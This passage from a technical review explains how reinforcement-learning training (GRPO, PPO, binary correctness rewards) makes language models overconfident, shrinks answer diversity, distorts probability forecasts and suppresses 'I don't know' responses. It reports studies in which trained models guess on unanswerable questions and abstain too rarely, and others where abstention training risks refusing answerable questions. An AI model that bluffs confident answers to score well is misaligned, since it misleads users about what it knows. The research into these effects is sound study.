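With the standard prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and cut its abstentions by 61.7. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. Each extra guess therefore gains 0.09 points on average when only accuracy counts, but would lose about 0.81 if each error subtracted 1 point.

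The premise that benchmark scores guide developers has the least support. It is plausible, but the papers assert it without examining any actual decisions. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Benchmarks can therefore encourage guessing without making it inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues tested how that pressure would affect a safeguard against hallucination. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When they stated the scoring rule in the prompt, a format they call an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for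 wrong answers. Part of that improvement came from a change to the safeguard itself, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining when there was no penalty.

The open rubrics also showed that the models judged their own chances of being correct poorly. Although the scoring rule was in the prompt, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 when the safeguard was absent. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating a penalty at test time is evidently not enough to make a trained model abstain when it should.

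### From benchmark scores to training rewards

A benchmark score influences which models people build and release, while a training reward changes the model's weights directly. OpenAI's summary of the research also notes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three influences on abstention: the training signal, the selection of models by benchmark, and deployment decisions. On this account, better benchmarks change the training signal only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions, as some do with GSM8K's school maths problems.

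The guess-or-abstain calculation applies to RLVR without any premise about developers, because training maximizes the score directly. But unlike the benchmark argument, it requires the model to abstain sometimes during training. If the model never writes "I don't know", the reward has no such responses to make less likely. Ravikumar argues that outcome rewards select against declining to answer across the entire training distribution. That is too strong for GRPO, since a group of responses with no correct answer has no effect.

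Neither paper by Kalai and colleagues trains a model with a binary reward and measures how often it abstains, so they predict this effect of RLVR rather than demonstrate it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate the two empirically.

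*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that hallucination follows from the transformer architecture of language models, that incentives affect only its surface expression, and that only an addition to the architecture can eliminate it. Both sides accept that a language model will lack some facts, so they disagree mainly about whether abstaining can keep the resulting errors out of its answers. The GPT-5-mini results show that it can keep out most of them. The model answered 77% of the questions wrongly when the prompt told it to guess and 21% when it was free to abstain, though even then it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

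## How reinforcement learning concentrates probability on one answer

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy gives all its probability to the answer most likely to be correct. Training moves towards that policy through a feedback loop that researchers call sharpening. When the model samples an answer and the checker rewards it, the update makes that answer more likely. The model then samples it more often, and each rewarded sample reinforces it again.

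### Ten updates on one question

Take the question about the divisors of 360 again, and suppose that the model's solutions end in only two ways: in 24 (correct) with probability 37.5%, or in 18 with probability 62.5%. Suppose also that each answer has its own score, and that raising a score raises that answer's probability at the expense of the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive how a single sample moves such scores. A sample with a positive advantage raises its own score and lowers all the others, and a sample with a negative advantage does the opposite. Averaged over many samples, and ignoring clipping, the score z of output i changes by

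$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i A_i$$

where π is the output's current probability, A its advantage and η the step size. An output that the model writes often therefore gets a larger push, up or down, than a rare one with the same advantage.

The table follows the two answers with η = 0.5, which is far larger than in real training. It assumes each group of samples contains the two answers in exact proportion to their current probabilities. The last column is the entropy of the answers, −Σ π ln π, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.69 when two answers are equally likely.

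| Updates so far | Probability of 24 | Advantage of 24 | Advantage of 18 | Answer entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5% | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 49.3% | +1.01 | −0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 61.6% | +0.79 | −1.27 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 72.3% | +0.62 | −1.62 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 85.9% | +0.41 | −2.47 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 96.0% | +0.20 | −4.91 | 0.17 |

The first update raises the score of 24 by 0.5 × 0.375 × 1.29 = 0.24 and lowers the score of 18 by the same amount. Updates are largest when the answers are equally likely. When the correct answer has a probability of 1%, the update is only a fifth as large as at 50%, so the loop starts slowly for rare answers.

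Entropy rises slightly at first because 24 began as the less likely answer. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule for single tokens in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one raises it. A token counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the text. In many RLVR runs, the changes that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it, and entropy quickly drops to near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

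### Does the best policy write only one solution?

Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim (Proposition 4.1) that, without an entropy term in the objective, any optimal policy gives probability 1 to a single correct solution, meaning one complete text.

The claim that an optimal policy must put all its probability on one solution is false as stated. If two solutions are correct, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them earns a reward of 1 every time, and so does a policy that splits it 90 to 10. The optimum only requires that wrong solutions have zero probability. Ma and colleagues prove this weaker result first in their detailed proof. They arrive at a single solution only by considering the extreme points of the set of possible distributions, which by definition put all their probability on one output.

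The mistake matters little for confidence in a final answer when only one answer is right. Every correct solution to the divisor question ends in 24, so any optimal policy gives 24 a probability of 1, no matter how many different solutions it produces. The mistake matters more for tasks such as programming, where many different outputs pass the checker.

Collapse onto one correct solution can still happen, but the cause is how solutions are sampled during training. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that the smallest change that reaches a given accuracy, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. Suppose correct solution A has a probability of 40%, correct solution B has 20%, and wrong solutions share the other 40%. After the smallest change that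 reaches 90% accuracy, A would have 60% and B 30%, which is still a ratio of two to one.

With the average update above, by contrast, A's score rises twice as fast as B's, because the two have the same advantage but the model samples A twice as often. If the steps are small, A has about 69% of the probability and B 21% when accuracy reaches 90%. At 99% accuracy, A has about 88% and B 11%. These figures assume that each solution has a separate score, but a real network shares its parameters across solutions, so they show the direction of the drift rather than its size.

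Ma and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding one would make the optimum the proportional change that Wu and colleagues describe, so the ratio between A and B would stay the same. But the penalty does little to preserve the probability of wrong answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of the answer 18 in the divisor example would fall from 62.5% to less than 0.01%.

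### Changing the entropy during training

Jin and colleagues tested which updates cause entropy collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths questions. The table shows the average entropy per token at the end of each run and the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. "Four updates" means the model's parameters changed four times for each batch of samples.

| Training | Final token entropy | Accuracy |
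| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.02 | 45.0% |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.01 | 42.3% |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% |
| Four updates, upper clipping limit of 28% instead of 20% | 0.54 | 44.0% |
| Four updates, entropy term that switches on below 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% |

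Training only on successes drove entropy close to zero, while training only on failures more than doubled it. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast. This supports the sharpening account, since successful solutions consist mostly of tokens the model already wrote often. The clipping result also fits, because a 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60% before clipping takes effect, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Loosening the limit gives rare but successful tokens more room to rise.

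The last row shows that a model can gain accuracy without losing its entropy. The run that kept entropy near its starting level was slightly more accurate than ordinary GRPO.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues added the entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. A positive coefficient rewards the model for spreading its probability and a negative one for concentrating it. They used coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. They measured confidence as the average log probability per token, separately for correct and incorrect responses.

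Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After ordinary GRPO, both were more probable and the gap between them was smaller. Both changes shrank as the entropy coefficient increased from −0.001 to 0 (no entropy term), 0.001 and 0.002, and entropy also collapsed less. Jin and colleagues conclude that miscalibration worsens as entropy collapses, but they present the result as plots of the distributions and don't report ECE.

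Part of this result is true by definition. Token entropy is the expected negative log probability of the tokens that a model samples, so a model with lower entropy gives its own responses higher probabilities on average. The narrowing gap is more informative, but it may be partly due to the fact that log probabilities can't rise above zero and both groups were approaching that limit. The experiment shows that developers can raise or lower token-probability confidence by controlling entropy, but not that a positive coefficient makes a model's confidence match its accuracy.

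Successes may not be the only cause of the higher probabilities. Jin and colleagues repeated the work with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again found higher probabilities and a narrower gap after GRPO. But when they trained this model only on tokens with advantages of zero or less, the average probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses still rose, even though this training should have made its sampled responses less likely.

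### Uncertain tokens, settled answers

Token entropy includes every choice of wording and method, even those that don't affect the answer. A model might factorize 360 as 36 × 10 half the time and as 8 × 45 the other half. The entropy at that choice is 0.69, but if the model always reaches 24 either way, the entropy of the answer is zero.

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of entropy in five publicly released RLVR models and the models they were trained from. They sampled 32 responses to each question on five maths benchmarks and calculated answer entropy from how often each final answer appeared.

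| RLVR model | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.16 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.54 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which is equivalent to going from 3.7 equally likely answers to 1.9. Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B, so these models became less certain about individual tokens even though their final answers varied less.

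The developers of both models used methods meant to prevent entropy collapse, including the looser upper clipping limit. Those methods may have kept token entropy up, but they didn't keep the final answers varied. This limits what the entropy-coefficient experiment can show, because Jin and colleagues found that token entropy closely tracked the variety of word sequences in the responses but didn't measure the variety of final answers. A positive coefficient could preserve different phrasings of the same answer and leave the model just as certain of it.

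### Certainty about wrong answers

After ten updates, the model gives 24 a probability of 96%, which is justified because 24 is right. The model is overconfident only if it is also confident on questions it gets wrong. A working checker never rewards wrong answers, so confidence in them must have another cause.

Ma and colleagues argue that near-certainty spreads from solved questions to similar ones. A network's scores change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question will also be nearly certain on inputs close to it. But the correct answer can change abruptly. For example, 360 has 24 divisors and 361 has only 3. The argument makes overconfidence on new questions plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the certainty spreads or whether a network represents 360 and 361 as close together.

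In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR on school competition maths. They sampled 256 responses per question and sorted the questions by how many of the original model's responses were correct. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original model almost never solved, where the trained models often concentrated probability on wrong answers.

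Accuracy, by contrast, rose mainly on questions of middling difficulty. For the 1.5B model, the gains were:

| Correct responses out of 256 before training | Gain in success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 points |
| 1–4 | 0.6 points |
| 17–64 | 24.7 points |
| 65–128 | 36.6 points |

Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to GRPO getting no training signal from a group with no correct response. If the model solves a question in 2 out of 256 attempts, about 94% of its groups of eight responses will be all wrong, compared with about 2% for a question it solves in 96 out of 256. Easier questions therefore determine most updates, which also affect the answers to hard questions because the parameters are shared. These updates can make an answer to a hard question more probable whether or not it is correct.

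Training made each question's most common answer more frequent, and on some questions it also changed that answer from wrong to right. On the 500 test questions, the 1.5B model's most common answer was correct 72.0% of the time before training and 80.8% afterwards. On the remaining 19.2%, the most common answer was wrong after training, so any further concentration of probability on it is overconfidence.

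Kim and colleagues also conclude that training makes the model worse at the hardest questions, but their evidence for this is weaker. Of the test questions that the 1.5B model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 16.7% were never solved after training. Chance could explain that, because a model with a constant 1 in 256 chance of solving a question would fail all of its next 256 attempts 37% of the time.

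Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence of losses, because they counted both gains and losses, usually with thousands of attempts per question. Across 3,404 questions in maths, science, programming and other subjects, a later version of ProRL failed on 175 that its starting model had solved at least once, and solved 48 that its starting model had not. Chance alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses.

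On a puzzle task called leg_counting, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, 30% within two and still only 30% within 1,024. The model it was trained from solved 4% in one attempt and 40% within 1,024.

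## How GRPO's reward normalization distorts probability forecasts

The causes of overconfidence discussed so far start from a reward that ignores confidence, but GRPO can also cause it under a reward that favours honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Although this is a proper scoring rule, GRPO pushed the forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The cause is normalization, the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards after subtracting their average.

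### One reward, four algorithms

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group. The third is GRPO with only the division removed.

The synthetic dataset had 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a "yes" answer, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and each question's answer was drawn with that probability. The model was a table of adjustable probabilities, not a neural network. Its only input was the category, and its output was a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99.

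They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a large gene-suppression experiment. Each prompt named a gene and described a feature of the cell using 15 marker genes. The model had to estimate the probability that suppressing the named gene with CRISPR would strongly affect that feature. The effect was strong in half the cases, and the model was tested on suppressed genes that were absent from training.

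In the table, ECE measures the gap between the forecasts and how often the answer was "yes". AUROC is the chance that a random "yes" case received a higher forecast than a random "no" case, and accuracy is the share of correct answers when any forecast above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
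| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Such a forecaster is 99% confident but right 75.1% of the time, and the difference is its ECE of 0.239. This didn't reduce accuracy, because every forecast stayed on the correct side of 50%, but it did reduce AUROC, because a category with a 55% rate got the same forecast as one with a 95% rate.

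Clipping did not cause GRPO's miscalibration. With ten clipped updates per batch instead of one, GRPO's ECE was still 0.239 and the other algorithms' ECE stayed at 0.008 or below, even with a very tight clipping limit.

For the CRISPR results, Bereket and Leskovec tested all four algorithms at step 180. For the other three, this was the checkpoint with the best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward began falling early in training, but they still used step 180 because they wanted to see where its forecasts would settle. Its ECE of 0.292 therefore shows the result of continued training, and a developer who stopped when the validation reward peaked would have had a better model.

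### How the division favours extreme forecasts

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 in four attempts. All four rewards depend on the same outcome. The table gives each forecast's advantage under both outcomes, and its average advantage when the event happens 70% of the time.

| Forecast | No division: yes | no | Average | With division: yes | no | Average |
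| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.149 | +0.317 | −0.009 | −1.46 | +1.28 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.029 | +0.012 | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| 0.8 | +0.139 | −0.376 | −0.016 | +1.36 | −1.52 | +0.50 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average and 0.8 the lowest, but dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.8 by far the highest. This happens because the four rewards lie closer together if the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.10) than if it doesn't (0.25). The heavy penalty that 0.8 receives after a "no" should deter the model from overstating its confidence. The division makes that penalty about four times as large, but it makes the gain after a "yes" about ten times as large.

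Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form. Let p be the event's true probability, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards after a "yes" and after a "no". For large groups, the average advantage of a forecast p̂ is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

where r is the reward and μ₁ and μ₀ are its averages under the two outcomes. Without the division, the weights would be p and 1 − p. With it, they are p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, so the model trains as if the event's probability were

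$$p' = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1+(1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

If the forecasts cluster tightly around some value m, the standard deviation of the reward is roughly proportional to the size of its slope at m. That slope is 1/m for log p̂ and −1/(1 − m) for log(1 − p̂), so σ₁/σ₀ is roughly (1 − m)/m.

For a well-calibrated model with p = 0.7 and m = 0.7, the spreads are proportional to 1/0.7 and 1/0.3. The weights become 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the target moves to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. Once the forecasts cluster there, the spreads are more unequal and the target moves to about 0.93. In odds, the pattern is simple:

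$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The odds start at 7 to 3, and each round multiplies them by 7/3 again, as if a forecaster kept treating the same evidence as new. Unless the event's chance is exactly one half, only a forecast of certainty is stable. The forecast for an event with a 55% chance drifts more slowly, because each round multiplies its odds by only 1.22, but it also ends at certainty. The rounds are a simplification, since in real training the forecasts move gradually and the target moves with them. Their end point matches the synthetic experiment, where the forecast for every category went to 0.01 or 0.99.

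If a model's forecasts are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1, its rewards have the same spread whether or not the event happens, so there is no bias. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this by simulating the advantages for an event with a 70% chance. The bias appeared once the forecasts had gathered near 0.7, and it was larger when they were near certainty. Learning the correct probability therefore creates the bias that then pushes the model's forecasts past that probability.

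Replacing the logarithmic reward with another proper scoring rule doesn't help. If 0.7 is the best forecast for an event with a 70% chance, then at that forecast 0.7 times the reward's slope after a "yes" must cancel 0.3 times its slope after a "no". This fixes the sizes of the slopes in the ratio 3 to 7 for any smooth strictly proper rule, so a tight cluster of forecasts gets the same push as under the logarithmic reward. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that the problem was general and found a similar bias in simulations with a Brier reward, but they did not give a formal argument.

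Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence earlier in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, which used a Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% after training without dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are nearly certain, but many of these were exactly 0 or 1. One gave a probability of 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, which was unlikely but possible.

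### When there are more than two outcomes

Overconfidence is not the only possible result. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent that searches dated news articles and then gives a probability for each of several outcomes. They extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. If outcome k has probability q_k given the agent's evidence, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, then in large groups the division moves the target to

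$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target stays correct only if all the spreads are equal. It becomes sharper if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. With other patterns, it can become flatter or shift probability from one outcome to another.

For example, suppose three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. The model's forecasts cluster around these values, varying slightly in the leader's chance but always splitting the remainder between the other two in the same proportion. Under the logarithmic reward, the spread of rewards is proportional to 1/0.40 if the leader wins and 1/0.60 otherwise. Dividing by this spread changes the target to 31%, 40% and 29%, so training would push the model towards the wrong favourite without making it any more certain.

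Ye and colleagues found sharpening in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, using a Brier reward and a logarithmic reward in each case. The table shows the results on 3,188 forecasts. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and an unusable forecast counts as 2.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Without | Unusable forecasts with division | Without |
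| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Unusable forecasts account for roughly half of the gap under the Brier reward. The two runs with the logarithmic reward are a cleaner comparison, because both produced few unusable forecasts and the gap is just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, removing the division still improved scores significantly under both rewards, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mainly worsened calibration, and the models trained with it were more confident.

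Their formula assumes that all attempts in a group have the same evidence, but the real agent ran a separate search in each attempt. The evidence that the division harms such an agent therefore comes more from the experiment than from the formula. In their final system, they still subtracted the group average but dropped the division.

### Training without the division

Other forecasting projects have also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though not always for calibration. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did so for stability, because rewards within a group can be nearly identical and dividing by a tiny number inflates small differences. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter forecaster with a Brier reward and no division. Neither project reports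 a comparison that isolates the effect on confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score for faithfully expressing its uncertainty in numbers by an average of 0.06.

Dropping the division can cause other problems. Without it, the model Turtel and colleagues trained sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, though they reduced this by penalizing such text. *GDPO* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained with one reward for correct tool calls and another for correct formatting. The model formatted 76% of its outputs correctly after standard GRPO but none after GRPO without the division, although its average accuracy was nearly the same.

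Even without the division, subtracting the group average changes the training objective if a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as a bonus for variety does. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. When they used GRPO with two samples per question and no division to train a model to reproduce the spread of human opinions on survey questions, the model collapsed onto the majority answer. The forecasting rewards in this section avoid this problem because they score each response separately.

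### Maths questions with fixed answers

The division causes this bias only when the model outputs a probability and outcomes vary for the same prompt or for prompts the model can't tell apart. The CRISPR data are an example of the second case. There, each prompt had one recorded result, but the model couldn't determine it with certainty from the gene names.

Maths training with a binary correctness reward meets neither condition. The model outputs an answer, and the answer key never changes, so there are no separate standard deviations for "yes" and "no" to distort the target. If the model solves a question with probability P, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(P(1 − P)). *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that dividing by this standard deviation changes the size of the question's average update but not its direction. The update doubles for a question the model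 solves half the time and grows about tenfold for one it solves 1% of the time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √P instead of P, the probability of a correct answer. Both quantities are highest when P is 1, so the division doesn't change which answer the training favours.

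The division also seems to have little effect on maths accuracy. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model averaged 23.4% on four competition benchmarks after GRPO with the division and 23.5% after GRPO without it. The extra weight it gives some questions could still affect confidence through the parameters that all questions share. But the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found can't explain the overconfidence of models trained on maths with binary rewards, and removing the division would not stop those models from concentrating their probability on one answer.

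## Why trained models stop saying "I don't know"

Unanswerable questions, which lack a necessary fact or rest on a false premise, are a useful test of behavioural confidence because any definite answer is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues predicted that a binary correctness reward would favour guessing over abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small models trained with PPO on about 40,000 DeepScaleR maths problems, all of which had answers. The trained models almost never said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, even though the prompt invited them to.

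### Problems with a missing piece

To make unanswerable problems, Song and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite problems from DeepScaleR. It could delete a key fact or make it vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could also leave a problem alone if no change seemed plausible.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. The altered version leaves out "beginning with 1". The numbers 27 to 44 with 37 erased now fit just as well, so the problem has no single answer. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained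 on altered problems identified the starting number and the length of the list as unknown, and answered "I don't know".

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of the ones o3-mini rewrote to be properly unanswerable. The test set contains only problems that people had verified.

Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and only those exact words in the final answer counted as a refusal. A response that pointed out the flaw but still gave a number counted as an answer, and so did "no solution".

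### How refusals disappear

Song and colleagues tested models on 600 unanswerable maths word problems from UMWP, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware (such as "where are all aliens located?"), and 246 problems they altered themselves, which they call SUM. Refusals were already uncommon before training, when each model's average rate across the three tests was between 0% and about 20%. After training, the rate fell for every model on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of the UMWP problems to refusing 8%. The final rates across all models and tests ranged from 0% to 16%.

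Trained models stop saying "I don't know" because refusals never earned a reward in training. If PPO's second network predicts a reward of 0.4 and the model refuses, the refusal earns 0.4 less than predicted and becomes less likely. Inviting the model to refuse in the prompt doesn't change this, because refusing still earns no reward.

The training data contained only answerable questions, so refusing was always a mistake and the model learned to refuse less. Nothing taught it to keep refusing unanswerable questions. Training also changed parameters that the model uses for other subjects, which would explain why refusals fell on factual questions too.

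### Adding unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The reward was still 1 or 0, and refusing an answerable problem still earned 0. The table compares training on answerable problems alone with training on the mixture. The last column averages five maths benchmarks.

| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | SUM refusals | Maths accuracy |
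| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0 and 8 points of accuracy, depending on the benchmark. The largest loss was on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, though Song and colleagues averaged the results over eight runs.

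The 1.5B model barely learned to refuse when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% were. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only if the model writes one. Each update used 1,024 problems with one attempt at each, so at 10% it included about 100 unanswerable problems. A model that refuses 1% of those produces about one rewarded refusal per update. The learning curves fit this explanation, since the two instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse within 50 updates, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150.

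Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems can lower a model's maths accuracy. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems and can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, it earns an average reward of 0.45 per problem by always answering and 0.10 by always refusing. If 50% are unanswerable, it earns 0.25 by always answering and 0.50 by always refusing, so refusing everything becomes the better strategy. The real models didn't refuse everything, but at 50% Qwen2.5-7B's average maths accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

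### Judgment or a habit of refusing

A model that refused every question would score 100% on all three refusal tests. So without a matching test on answerable questions, high refusal rates can't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that their models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, not just to pick up on surface cues.

In maths, Qwen2.5-7B must have been distinguishing answerable problems from unanswerable ones, at least roughly. It refused 81% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP but still solved 88% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, so it can't have refused more than 12% of those. Song and colleagues report no results on answerable factual questions, so the rise in refusals from 1% to 94% on SelfAware could mean that the model learned to recognise unanswerable questions, or that it started refusing anything that isn't maths.

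Models trained to abstain can learn to rely on surface cues. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know" (2025)* describes models that learned by SFT when to abstain from questions about a robot's surroundings. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the images, because the wording of the questions showed which ones were unanswerable.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing test on factual questions, though with a different training method. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL with a variant of GRPO on trivia, maths and long-form questions, and made a quarter of the maths problems unanswerable. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.1, so guessing was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 10%.

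They then tested the models on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, where every question has an answer. The table gives the results for the version of training they adopted. The "no answer" column covers every response not marked correct or wrong, so it may include some unreadable ones.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% | 34% → 61% |
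| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 2.0% → 26.2% | 37% → 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% | 4% → 12% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% | 47.0% → 83.6% | 4% → 13% |

Declining a question that the model would have got wrong is good judgment, even though all of these refusals are strictly false refusals, since the questions have answers. SimpleQA tests this judgment better than TriviaQA, because the training data included questions from TriviaQA's training set. After training, Qwen3-4B gave 80% fewer answers on SimpleQA. If it had dropped answers at random, its correct answers would have fallen from 2.7% to about 0.5%, but they fell only to 1.8%. It therefore refused selectively, although it lost about a third of its correct answers.

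This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to refuse with some judgment when training includes factual questions and a small reward for refusing. Unanswerable maths problems alone might not have had the same effect.

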